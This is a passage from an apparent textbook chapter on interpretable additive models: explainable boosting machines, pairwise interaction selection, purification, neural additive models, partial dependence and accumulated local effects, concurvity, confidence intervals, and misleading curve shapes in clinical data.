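Splines offer another way to control how much a curve bends. For one feature, a smoothing spline is the function f that minimises

Σ (r − f(x))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The first part is the squared distance between the curve and the partial residuals r. The second part adds up the squared second derivative, which is large where the curve bends sharply and zero along a straight line. The constant λ controls how heavily bending is penalized. With λ at zero, the curve can pass through every point, and as λ grows, it approaches a straight line. The resulting curve is made of cubic polynomials that join smoothly.

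An additive model can have a separate λ for each feature. In *Generalized Additive Models, Cubic Splines and Penalized Likelihood*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1987) showed that with cubic splines, the loop of smoothing steps maximises a penalised likelihood, which is higher when the curves fit the data better and lower when they bend more.

A penalty on bending also discourages sudden jumps, but some real effects have them. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) found that predicted risk in intensive-care records changed sharply at particular levels of bilirubin and of a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. Decision trees can represent these jumps easily because their predictions change abruptly at each cut.

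### The explainable boosting machine

An EBM replaces backfitting's smoother with small trees and takes many tiny steps instead of full ones. Training begins by sorting each numerical feature's values into bins. The R version of the software uses 255 bins per feature by default, according to its manual, *Fit Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Jenkins, Nori and colleagues, 2026). Every value in a bin receives the same contribution, so the bins limit how fine the curve can be. By default, InterpretML's Python version gives missing values their own bin and pools categories with fewer than ten cases.

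The algorithm then fits a small tree to the residuals using only the first feature. In the R version, a tree has at most three leaves, so it cuts the feature's range in at most two places. The algorithm multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate, 0.01 by default, adds the result to the feature's curve and recalculates the residuals. It repeats these steps for each remaining feature to complete one round.

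Two rounds of fitting on the four patients show the process. Each tree has two leaves and the learning rate is 0.5, to keep the numbers simple. The intercept is 6, so the residuals start at −5, 0, −1 and +6, with a total squared error of 62.

The ages can be cut in three places. Cutting between 60 and 70 and predicting the average on each side lowers the error to 14, compared with 37 for a cut in the middle and 28.7 for a cut between 40 and 50. The first tree therefore predicts −2 for the three younger patients and +6 for the oldest. Half of each prediction goes into the age curve: −1, −1, −1 and +3. The remaining steps work the same way.

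| Step | Tree's output | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | −5 | 0 | −1 | +6 |
| Round 1, age | up to 60: −2; over 60: +6 | −4 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Round 1, blood pressure | normal: −2; high: +2 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Round 2, age | under 50: −3; 50 and over: +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Round 2, blood pressure | normal: −0.5; high: +0.5 | −1.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 |

The last four columns give the residuals after each step. After two rounds, the total squared error is 4.25.

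The model's two age trees depend only on age, so their scaled outputs can be added at each age, giving −2.5 at 40, −0.5 at 50 and 60, and +3.5 at 70. Adding the blood-pressure trees in the same way gives −1.25 for normal and +1.25 for high. These sums are the lookup tables mentioned in the first section, and they replace the trees. The prediction for patient D is 6 + 3.5 + 1.25 = 10.75 days. However many trees were used in training, a feature with 255 bins has about 255 numbers in its table, and plotting them gives its shape function. For yes/no outcomes, the trees fit the outcome minus the predicted probability, and the tables hold log-odds.

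Further rounds would bring the error on these four patients to zero by memorising them, because the age curve can take a different height for each one. To avoid this, the R version by default sets aside 15% of the training rows and stops when 50 rounds have brought no improvement on those rows, or after 5,000 rounds at most.

The low learning rate splits an effect more evenly between correlated features. Suppose two columns are identical and a tree on either could remove the whole residual. At a learning rate of 1, the first column would get the entire effect, as in backfitting. At 0.01, the first tree removes 1% of the residual and the second removes 1% of the remaining 99%. If this continues until no residual is left, the columns get 50.25% and 49.75% of the effect. The low rate therefore makes the order of the features almost irrelevant, as Nori and colleagues intended, but it doesn't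 show which of two correlated features is responsible for the effect.

The software also repeats the whole training on different random parts of the data, 16 times by default, and averages the resulting curves. This is called bagging, and it evens out steps that depend on a few cases. A model with 30 features could involve up to 16 × 5,000 × 30 = 2.4 million trees, which is why EBMs train more slowly than similar methods. The default settings also differ between versions of the software. *ebm*, an R wrapper for the Python library, lists defaults of 1,024 bins and a learning rate of 0.04, so two analysts who report using an EBM "with default settings" may have used different settings.

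### How much would a curve change with new data?

Analysts usually put error bands on EBM curves by refitting the model to resampled data and measuring how much the curves vary. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, object that this takes a lot of computation and has only a heuristic justification. They change the boosting update so that the bands can be calculated from statistical theory.

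Ordinary boosting adds up the trees, but their version averages them, so after b rounds a curve equals the learning rate λ times the average of its b trees. Each new tree has less influence than the last, and the curves converge, but at too small a scale. In the simplest case, where the trees can fit every residual exactly, the model stops changing when f = λ(y − f), where f is the prediction and y the outcome, both measured from the average outcome. Solving for f gives λ/(1 + λ) × y, which is only half the right value when λ is 1. Multiplying by (1 + λ)/λ corrects the scale.

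Fang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each curve's estimate at a given point approaches a normal distribution as the data grow. This gives a confidence interval at every point without refitting, and the time to calculate it depends on the number of bins and features but not on the number of rows. They assume that the true relationship is additive, so an interval around a smoking curve would describe uncertainty about the average effect. It could be narrow even if smoking affected young and old people very differently.

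### Choosing pairs with FAST

A GA2M can represent such differences through terms for pairs of features, but there are many pairs to choose from. The pneumonia data in the previous section had 46 features, so there were 1,035 possible pairs. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced FAST, a quick test that ranks the pairs.

The algorithm first fits all the one-feature curves, freezes them and calculates the residuals. For each pair of features, FAST then makes one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants. It predicts the average residual in each quadrant and calculates the remaining squared error. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the lowest error it finds. The program stores running totals in advance, so it can calculate the four averages for any combination of cuts without going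 through the data again.

The age-and-smoking table from the first section shows why the test needs both cuts. The additive model left residuals of +1 and −1 for the young and −1 and +1 for the old. Cutting on age alone or smoking alone leaves an average residual of zero on each side. Cutting on both separates the four groups, and correcting each group by its average residual removes the error completely. An ordinary tree chooses its first cut by looking at one feature, so its choice here would be more or less random. Lou and colleagues therefore fit pair terms with small trees that cut one feature once and then cut the other separately on each side, and they search for a good combination of all three cuts.

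In tests on artificial data with known interactions, FAST usually ranked every interacting pair of features above every other pair when the data had 10 features and a million rows. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, it needed at least a million rows to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In another test, with 10,000 rows and 11 interacting pairs, FAST put ten of them at the top of its list and missed the weakest. It took about ten seconds, including fitting the additive model. Grove, a more thorough method that compares models with and without each interaction, found all 11 but took almost a week.

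Correlated features can mislead the FAST test. When Lou and colleagues added a decoy feature that had a correlation of 0.95 with one member of a truly interacting pair, FAST also selected the pair containing the decoy. This did limited harm because boosting then used both pairs and quickly reduced the false pair's weight. FAST only proposes candidates, so a pair it selects can still contribute little to the fitted model.

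Careful selection matters most when the model can include only a small fraction of the pairs. On a telecommunications dataset with 48 features, Lou and colleagues allowed 1,000 of the 1,128 possible pairs. Random pairs reduced the root mean squared error from 21.6 to 11.4, and FAST's choice reduced it only slightly more, to 10.6. On Gisette, which has 5,000 features and about 12.5 million pairs, the GAM misclassified 3.95% of cases. Adding 1,000 random pairs reduced this to 3.53%, and adding 1,000 pairs from FAST reduced it to 2.91%.

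A fitted pair term is a table with a number for every combination of the two features' bins, and analysts usually draw it as a heat map. Each pair adds one lookup to a prediction. The bins are often coarser than those for single curves because the cases are spread over many more cells. In the *ebm* wrapper, the default limit for interactions is 64 bins per feature, which allows up to 4,096 cells per pair.

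### Choosing interactions with a foundation model

FAST tests pairs of features one at a time and cannot identify terms with three features. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, TabDistill, which uses a tabular foundation model. This is a neural network that has already learned from a very large number of tables and can make predictions on a new one from its labelled rows, without ordinary training. Jia and colleagues mainly used TabPFN-2, which learned from synthetic tables.

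TabDistill gives the dataset to the foundation model and examines its predictions row by row. For each row, a method called SPEX hides different combinations of features, records how the prediction changes and fits a short formula to the changes. The formula shows which groups of features matter jointly for that row. TabDistill counts how often each group appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM as interaction terms. The foundation model only helps choose these terms. The EBM makes the final predictions by itself, so its curves and tables still describe the model exactly.

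Jia and colleagues compared selection methods on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. For each dataset, they ranked nine methods by the performance of the resulting EBM. The table shows average ranks, where lower is better. The regression ranks are based on average absolute error.

| Interactions allowed | TabDistill, regression | FAST, regression | TabDistill, AUC | FAST, AUC |
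|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill did best when the model could have only one interaction. Its lead was smaller with eight, and by AUC it fell slightly behind FAST with five or six. Ranks are a weak measure here because they hide the size of the differences. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, so a tiny disadvantage against all of them could lower FAST by seven places. The comparison also counted a three-feature term as one interaction, although such a term can represent much more than a pair can. Some of TabDistill's advantage may therefore come from these larger terms and not from better selection. With nine features there are only 36 pairs, so on these datasets an analyst could often include them all.

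In data from 1,538 advertisements for used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill selected a three-way interaction between longitude, latitude and model type, because the geographical pattern of prices differed between sport and other models. With ten interactions from each method, the EBM using TabDistill's interactions predicted prices better than those using interactions from FAST or RuleFit, an older method based on rules from trees. Its average error was about 536 in the price units of the data. But a reader needs a separate map for each model type to see the three-way interaction. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that TabDistill can pass on spurious interactions from the foundation model and often needs a lot of computation on large datasets.

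### Separating main effects from interactions

Once a model has pair terms, its one-feature curves, or main effects, are no longer unique. The age-and-smoking table, with risks of 1 and 3 for the young and 2 and 8 for the old, can be described exactly in several ways. One starts with young non-smokers at 1, adds 1 for being old and 2 for smoking, and adds another 4 for old smokers. Another takes the additive fit from the first section, in which smoking contributes −2 or +2, and corrects it with an interaction of plus or minus 1. A third puts all four risks in the pair table and leaves both main effects flat. All three give the same predictions, but the main effect of smoking is to add 2 points in the first, 4 in the second and nothing in the third.

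Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, argue that readers should interpret such a model only after a fixed rule has separated its main effects from its interactions. Their rule, which comes from the functional ANOVA decomposition, requires every row and column of a pair table to average zero. The interaction then contains only what the main effects cannot express. A nonzero row average is an effect of one feature and belongs in that feature's curve.

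Their algorithm, purification, moves these averages without changing any prediction. For example, it can start with all four risks in the pair table and equal numbers of people in each group. The average risk is 2 for the young and 5 for the old. Moving these averages to the age effect leaves −1 and +1 for the young, and −3 and +3 for the old. The remaining values average −2 for non-smokers and +2 for smokers. Moving these averages to the smoking effect leaves an interaction of +1 and −1 for the young, and −1 and +1 for the old. Finally, the age effects of 2 and 5 average 3.5, which moves to the intercept and leaves age effects of −1.5 and +1.5.

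The averages depend on how many people are in each group, so the decomposition is different for the other population in the first section, where three quarters of the people are young and half of each age group smoke.

| Part | Equal groups | Three quarters young |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Age: young, old | −1.5, +1.5 | −0.75, +2.25 |
| Smoking: no, yes | −2, +2 | −1.5, +1.5 |
| Interaction: young non-smoker, young smoker | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 |
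| Interaction: old non-smoker, old smoker | −1, +1 | −1.5, +1.5 |

The main effect of smoking falls from 4 points to 3, as it did in the additive fit, but every individual's predicted risk stays the same. An old smoker's predicted risk is still 2.75 + 2.25 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8. The rule makes the main effects unique only for a stated population, so smoking curves from two hospitals may differ because their patients differ in age.

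When features are correlated, setting the column averages to zero can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm alternates between rows and columns until both average zero. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly. Choosing the population to average over is harder, because most combinations of feature values are rare in any dataset. They tried weighting all cells equally, weighting them by the training data, and a mixture of the two. In additive models trained on the Florida arrest data and on COMPAS scores, the choice of weighting changed the size of the main effects and occasionally their direction.

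Purification also removed an absurd result from a model of Californian house prices made from trees with two cuts. The original surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, because the pair term included main effects of location, driven by Los Angeles and San Francisco.

GA2Ms need less purification because fitting starts with the one-feature curves and uses the pair terms only for what those curves leave unexplained. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification made no visible difference to the age curve, but it changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function that appeared in many pairs. Some purified curves were also rougher than the originals. Since the predictions had not changed, the roughness must already have been in the pair tables, where readers were less likely to notice it.

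The same ambiguity can affect research on interactions. Suppose that two genetic variants, each carried independently by half the population, raise a trait by 1 only when a person has both. Carriers of the first variant then average 0.5 and non-carriers average 0, so each variant has a main effect of 0.5 as well as interacting with the other. An earlier study used data of this kind, among others, and seemed to show that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues found that the interaction was equally strong in all of that study's simulated datasets except one, which had none, while the main effects differed by up to a factor of three. They interpreted the results as showing that forests more readily find interactions between features with strong main effects.

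### Neural additive models

A neural additive model keeps the GAM formula but uses a small neural network for each shape function. Each network receives one feature, and the model adds up their outputs. Training adjusts all the networks together, using the gradient of the total error, so it doesn't need to cycle through the features. The analyst still reads one curve per feature and doesn't need to interpret the networks' internal weights.

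Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves, which brings back the problem that splines have with jumps. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 evenly spaced input values, each with its own random probability of a yes. A standard network with 1,024 hidden units could not follow the jagged pattern even after 10,000 passes through the data. They designed a unit that computes

h(x) = f(e^w × (x − b))

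where w and b are learned numbers and f is a simple fixed function. Because w is in an exponent, a modest change in it can make the slope very steep. Networks of these units followed the pattern much better.

The same flexibility makes it easy to fit noise. Agarwal and colleagues needed several kinds of regularisation, such as randomly switching off units or whole features during training and penalising large weights or outputs. They also trained several models and overlaid their curves to show where the models disagreed. An analyst therefore has more settings to choose than with an EBM, but in their tests the accuracy was similar to an EBM's.

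The advantage of a neural additive model is that it can be part of a larger network. Using data from more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients, Agarwal and colleagues trained one to produce the parameters of a second model, which predicted the risk of death under different treatments. The curves showed how the estimated benefit of each drug varied with a marker of inflammation. Boosted trees cannot be used this way because training requires gradients to pass from the second model back into the curves. Several related prediction tasks can also share networks while keeping a separate curve for each task.

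Agarwal and colleagues used the intensive-care records to compare a model built from standard units with one built from the new units. The first had smooth curves and the second had jumpier ones, but they predicted deaths about equally well.

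## What does an effect curve show, and when does it mislead?

The two neural additive models of intensive-care deaths in the previous section predicted about equally well but had different curves. Each curve described its own model exactly, but they cannot both be right about how a patient's risk changes. A curve drawn for a black box only summarises the model, so it can also misrepresent the model itself.

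### Shape functions and partial dependence

Unlike a GAM's shape function, a partial dependence plot is not part of the model but an average taken after training. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced it as a way to interpret boosted trees. To find its height at age 70, an analyst sets every patient's age to 70, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives the curve. For feature x1 and n cases, the height at a value v is

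PD1(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, xi2, ..., xid)

where f is the model, xi2 to xid are the other features of case i, and the sum runs over all the cases.

For a GAM, on the scale where contributions add up, such as log-odds, the partial dependence curve is the shape function plus a constant. This is because setting x1 to v gives every case the same contribution f1(v), and the average of the other contributions does not depend on v. In a black-box model with interactions, setting age to 70 can raise one patient's prediction and lower another's, and the curve shows only the average.

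Friedman considered this average a useful summary as long as a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features. He also plotted pairs of features. In his model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, the plot for gallium and zirconium showed that neither element had much effect on the prediction when the other was at its lowest value.

### An example with two identical features

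Averaging causes more trouble when features are correlated. Suppose a model is f = x1 × x2, and x2 always equals x1 in the data, with values spread evenly from −1 to 1. The model then predicts x1² for every case in the data.

If a model predicts x1 × x2 and x2 averages zero across the data, the partial dependence plot for x1 is a flat line, even though the model multiplies by x1 in every prediction. To find the partial dependence at x1 = 1, an analyst sets x1 to 1 in every case, keeps each case's x2, and averages the predictions. Each prediction then equals x2, so the average is zero. At any other value v, the average is v × 0, which is also zero.

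The line is flat because the average includes pairs that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = −1. In this example the formula is known even for those pairs, but a fitted black box has had no data on them to learn from.

One alternative is a conditional average, which averages the predictions only over cases that really have x1 = v and gives v² in this example. But the resulting curve, called a marginal plot, also includes the effect of anything that varies with x1. If the model were f = x2, the marginal plot for x1 would be a line with slope 1, even though the model ignores x1. Friedman decided against conditional averages for this reason.

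Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. Apley and Zhu published the journal version in 2020. The method makes small changes to a feature, and only in cases that already have values nearby. For a model with two features,

ALE1(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz − c, with z running from z0 to v

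Here ∂f/∂x1 is the local effect, the rate at which the prediction changes when x1 rises slightly and x2 stays fixed. E[... | x1 = z] averages that rate over the cases with x1 = z. The integral adds up these averages from z0, the bottom of the feature's range, to v. The constant c shifts the curve so that its average is zero.

In the example, the local effect of x1 is x2. Cases with x1 = z also have x2 = z, so their average local effect is z. Integrating z from −1 to v gives (v² − 1)/2, and centring the result gives v²/2 − 1/6.

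| Value of x1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for cases with this value | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.33 |

The ALE curve for x2 is the same. The two ALE curves and the average prediction of 1/3 add up to x1², so they reproduce the prediction for every case in the data. Both partial dependence curves are flat, which leaves all the variation to the interaction.

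ALE can also mislead. The curve is equally high at x1 = −1 and x1 = 1, but moving a single case from −1 to 1 while x2 stays at −1 would lower its prediction from 1 to −1. The left half of the curve comes from cases with negative x2 and the right half from cases with positive x2, so the whole curve does not describe any one case. Apley discusses the same model with normally distributed features and concludes that it is unclear whether main effects mean anything when features are correlated and interact strongly. He advises also looking at the two-feature effect.

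### Accumulated local effects in practice

Software estimates ALE by cutting the feature's range into intervals. For each case in an interval, it makes one prediction with the feature set to the interval's upper edge and another with it set to the lower edge, then subtracts the second from the first. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. With four equal intervals, the example gives average changes of −0.375, −0.125, +0.125 and +0.375. The running total goes from 0 to −0.375, −0.5, −0.375 and back to 0, which matches (v² − 1)/2.

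Each difference is between two predictions for the same case, so anything that depends only on the other features cancels out. This is why ALE, like partial dependence, gives the correct curves for an additive model. ALE also needs only two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve. A partial dependence curve with 50 points therefore takes 25 times as many predictions as ALE.

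Apley tested both methods on 200 artificial cases in which x1 and x2 were nearly equal and the outcome was x1 + x2². A tree with 100 leaves fitted these data well, but its partial dependence curves were badly wrong. At low x1, the curve averaged in predictions for high x2, a combination absent from the data, and those predictions were much too high. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola. In a second test, he added noise and fitted neural networks to 50 fresh datasets. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use. The true relationship was additive in both tests, so the errors came from how the fitted models behaved away from the data.

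The width of the intervals can change an ALE curve considerably. In *RHALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) used 60 artificial cases in which a feature's effect followed a wave over half of the feature's range and was flat over the rest. Five equal intervals were too wide to follow the wave, and 50 left too few cases in each, which made the estimates noisy. Their method varies the widths, and it used six intervals for the wave and one for the flat part. It also reports how much the local effects vary around their average, because an ALE curve can be flat when opposite effects cancel (see the next section).

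### Concurvity

A GAM needs no averaging to produce its curves, but correlated features can make them ambiguous. If x1 and x2 are equal in the data, x1 + x2 and 2x1 give the same prediction for every case. The curves for x1 + x2 both have a slope of 1, while those for 2x1 have a slope of 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, so a reader would conclude that x2 does not matter. The model 11x1 − 9x2 also makes the same predictions, but in its plot x2 seems to lower the outcome steeply. More data of the same kind could not show which model is right. The curves therefore depend on the fitting algorithm, and backfitting and EBMs produce different ones, as the previous section showed.

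Statisticians call this problem concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as perfect if there are functions g1 to gp and a constant c0, not all zero, for which

c0 + g1(x1) + ... + gp(xp) = 0

in every case. One can add any multiple of this sum to a GAM without changing its predictions on the data. In the example, x1 − x2 = 0, and adding ten times this to x1 + x2 gives 11x1 − 9x2. Checking the ordinary correlations between features is not enough to find concurvity. If x1 is a random number with a distribution symmetric around zero and x2 is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, but |x1| − x2 is also zero in every case. A GAM can therefore move any effect of x2 into the curve for x1. The reverse is not always possible, because x2 does not record the sign of x1.

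Approximate concurvity is more common in practice. The models' predictions then differ slightly, and noise in the data can determine which curves look best. The choice of curves matters for cases in which the features differ. For x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the three models above predict 0, 2 and 20.

One remedy is to drop redundant features before fitting. Siems and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training of neural additive models and other GAMs that train by gradient descent. They minimise

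prediction error + λ × (average absolute correlation between pairs of contributions)

where the contributions are the values f1(x1), f2(x2) and so on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When they generated an outcome from x1 alone and made x2 identical to it, the unpenalised model used both features. The penalised model used one of them, chosen more or less at random. With a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, it was more likely to pick x1, the correct one.

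They also trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without it on Californian house prices, starting each from different random weights. In the models without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made both contributions small and reduced how much the importance of most features varied between models, but it raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. It also caused a new instability by pushing each model towards relying on either longitude or latitude, with the favoured feature varying between models.

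Zhang, Martinelli and John (*Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, 2025) object that settling on one set of curves does not make it correct. In one of their artificial datasets, the outcome depended directly on x1, x5 and x6, and x5 was the square of x3 plus a little noise. A neural additive model trained on those three features had an error of 0.528. Replacing x5 with x3 raised the error only to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs. An analyst using the second model would wrongly conclude that x3 affects the outcome directly.

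Zhang and colleagues also found that the penalty can remove the correlation between two contributions but leave a nonlinear dependence, so their separate roles remain unclear. They recommend showing experts several good models instead of one. This shows the ambiguity more clearly but loses much of the convenience of a single readable model. They accept that one stable model may be enough for automating a decision.

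### Equally accurate GAMs with different curves

Different algorithms can also produce different curves from the same data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted nine kinds of GAM, none with pair terms, to ten classification datasets with 457 to 284,807 rows and 6 to 57 features. They tuned each method separately and repeated the training on five random splits of each dataset.

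Four leading methods had average AUCs within about 0.002 of each other: EBMs, splines, FLAM, and a version of XGBoost limited to trees with one cut. FLAM gives each value of a feature its own height on the curve but penalises differences between neighbouring heights, so its curves are mostly flat, with occasional jumps.

The curves differed on important questions. In one dataset, the task was to predict reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a "best-first" version of the EBM showed almost none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, while FLAM's curve for the same feature was flat. The three models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, and each AUC varied by about 0.015 between splits, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer any of them.

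An ordinary EBM gives each feature a turn, while the best-first version always fits the next tree to the feature that reduces the error most. Features correlated with race can then absorb its effect before race is chosen, so the curve for race can be flat even when predictions differ by race. The ordinary EBM showed a larger effect of race, and Chang and colleagues recommend models of that kind for finding possible bias.

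Neglecting weak features can also make predictions worse for small groups. On census data about income, the best-first version's loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The results for defendants were less clear, because the loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants and 2% lower for Native Americans, and these groups had only 31 and 11 members.

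The true curves in real data are unknown, so Chang and colleagues also created data with known curves. They kept the features of six datasets and generated new outcomes from five kinds of fitted GAM. They then measured the average distance between each algorithm's curves and the true ones. In each test, the closest algorithm scored 100 and the furthest scored 0. The last column below takes each algorithm's lowest score across the five kinds of outcome and averages it over the six datasets.

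| Algorithm | Average AUC, ten real datasets | Worst-case curve score |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| XGBoost with one-cut trees | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| Best-first EBM | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20.3 |

Even the best worst-case scores were only slightly above 50, so no algorithm was reliable for every kind of true curve. Algorithms tended to do best on outcomes generated by their own kind of model. For example, splines recovered smooth curves well but curves with jumps badly. High accuracy was also a less reliable sign of correct curves for splines than for the other methods.

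Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs after ranking five algorithms on six equally weighted criteria. One criterion was the ability to detect sudden jumps, which favours trees. They did not test the small datasets on which smooth curves may do better. A practical lesson is to fit at least two kinds of GAM and distrust any pattern in a curve that appears in only one of them.

### Confidence intervals for a curve

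A curve also varies with the sample of data, even if the algorithm stays the same. The modified boosting method of Fang and colleagues, described in the previous section, provides an interval for this variation. At a given value of a feature, the approximate 95% interval is

estimated height ± 1.96 × σ × ‖r‖

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes, r lists each training outcome's weight in the estimated height, and ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the height were a plain average of 100 outcomes, each weight would be 0.01 and ‖r‖ would be 0.1. In Fang and colleagues' method, ‖r‖ is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of rows, so halving the width of an interval takes eight times as much data.

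At any one point on the curve, the share of samples whose interval contains the true height is guaranteed to approach 95% as the data grow. The true curve can still fall outside the band somewhere in much more than 5% of samples.

Besides additivity, the guarantee requires the noise to have the same spread everywhere. Fang and colleagues leave yes/no outcomes to future work, so the theory does not yet cover a model of pneumonia deaths. Each true curve must also be Lipschitz, meaning that when the feature changes, the curve's height changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. This excludes sudden jumps, although handling jumps is a main reason for using trees.

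The proof also requires the trees' cuts to be independent of the outcomes that set the leaf values, and to stop adapting after an initial period. Using separate data to choose the cuts would satisfy the first condition. Fang and colleagues report that their algorithms tend to work well even when these conditions are not met.

The version of the method that updates all features at once, with a high learning rate, also assumes no concurvity, meaning that no part of one feature's curve could be expressed through another feature. Independent features satisfy this exactly. A slower version allows some overlap, but less as features are added. With p features, the measure of overlap between any two must be below 1/(p − 1), which is about 5% for 20 features. A narrow interval therefore cannot rule out the ambiguity in the x1 + x2 example, because the theory assumes that such cases do not arise.

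Within these limits, the intervals did much better than the usual bands from refitted EBMs in a simulation by Fang and colleagues. They generated additive data with 1,000 rows and correlated features, then checked how often nominal 95% intervals for the overall prediction contained the true value.

| Features | Method | Intervals containing the truth | Average width | Prediction error | Seconds |
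|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refitted EBMs | 29.0% | 0.39 | 0.514 | 26.4 |
| 5 | Fang and colleagues | 95.1% | 2.61 | 0.661 | 3.0 |
| 20 | Refitted EBMs | 51.1% | 0.80 | 0.583 | 43.1 |
| 20 | Fang and colleagues | 94.8% | 3.90 | 1.004 | 11.6 |

The refitted EBMs predicted better, but their intervals were far too narrow. With five features, the intervals that achieved the stated coverage were almost seven times as wide. The test evaluated intervals for whole predictions, not individual curves, and used only ten simulated datasets for each number of features. The result is still a good reason to be wary of the narrow bands around many published EBM curves.

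### False shapes from missing values and treatment

A statistically stable curve can still have a shape that comes from how people recorded the data or treated the patients. Chang and colleagues found an example in the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. The P/F ratio measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Doctors often do not measure it in healthier patients, and the average value, 332, had replaced the missing measurements, so the predicted risk of death in the EBM and FLAM curves dropped sharply at exactly that value.

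Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of death is 12% for patients with a measured ratio near 332 and 3% for unmeasured patients. If nine out of ten patients recorded at 332 were unmeasured, the average risk at that value is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9%. A model that follows the data will then predict a risk of 3.9% for a new patient with a real measurement of 332, about a third of the correct 12%. The spline model in Chang and colleagues' comparison could not represent such a sharp drop, so it spread the error over ratios from 300 to 600 and underestimated risk throughout that range. Its smooth curve looked more plausible, but the error was harder to see.

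*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) also uses EBM curves, including one for the P/F ratio, to study missing data. A direct remedy is to give missing values their own term, separate from the curve for measured values. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) develops GAMs with such terms and proves that filling in missing values can lose predictive information even when every filled-in value is correct. In the P/F example, a filled-in value hides the informative fact that a doctor saw no need for the test. The separate term makes the curve for measured patients easier to trust, but the term itself depends on the hospital's testing habits, which may change.

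Treatment creates false shapes in effect curves even when the data are entered carefully. Patients whom doctors judge to be at higher risk may get better care and die less often, as with asthma patients in the pneumonia data. In the intensive-care records, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure rose overall but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors use these values as thresholds for treatment, so patients just above each one receive more aggressive care. *Hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions*, a news report on a 2025 study by Lengerich, Caruana, Nunnally and colleagues, argues for models that reveal such artefacts and adjust for them.

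The explanation is plausible, but the dips alone do not prove it. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. An analyst who finds a dip at a round number should therefore check whether treatment changes there, for instance by consulting the hospital's guidelines or medication records.

### Effects in the model and effects in the world

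An intervention changes something in the world and not just an input to the model, so the outcome may not follow the curve. Raising a patient's blood pressure slightly because the curve dips at 175 would be absurd, but the same mistake is easy to make in less obvious cases.

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) illustrates the difference between prediction and causation with students' grades. If studying raises grades, a teacher can use a regression to estimate how many hours a student studied from their grade. The fitted line rises, but adding points to the grade would not change how long the student had studied.

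They also point out that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a standard method for estimating causal effects. To estimate the average outcome if everyone had x1 = v, the adjustment takes the expected outcome at x1 = v for each combination of the other features, then averages these outcomes, weighting each combination by how common it is. Partial dependence does the same with a model's predictions in place of the expected outcomes. Since a GAM's shape function matches its partial dependence curve, the argument applies to GAMs too.

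The shared formula gives a causal effect only under strong conditions. The model must estimate the expected outcome well, including for combinations that are rare in the data. The other features must account for every common cause of x1 and the outcome, and none of them may be an effect of x1. Analysts need to know how the features came about to check these last two conditions, because predictive accuracy cannot confirm them.

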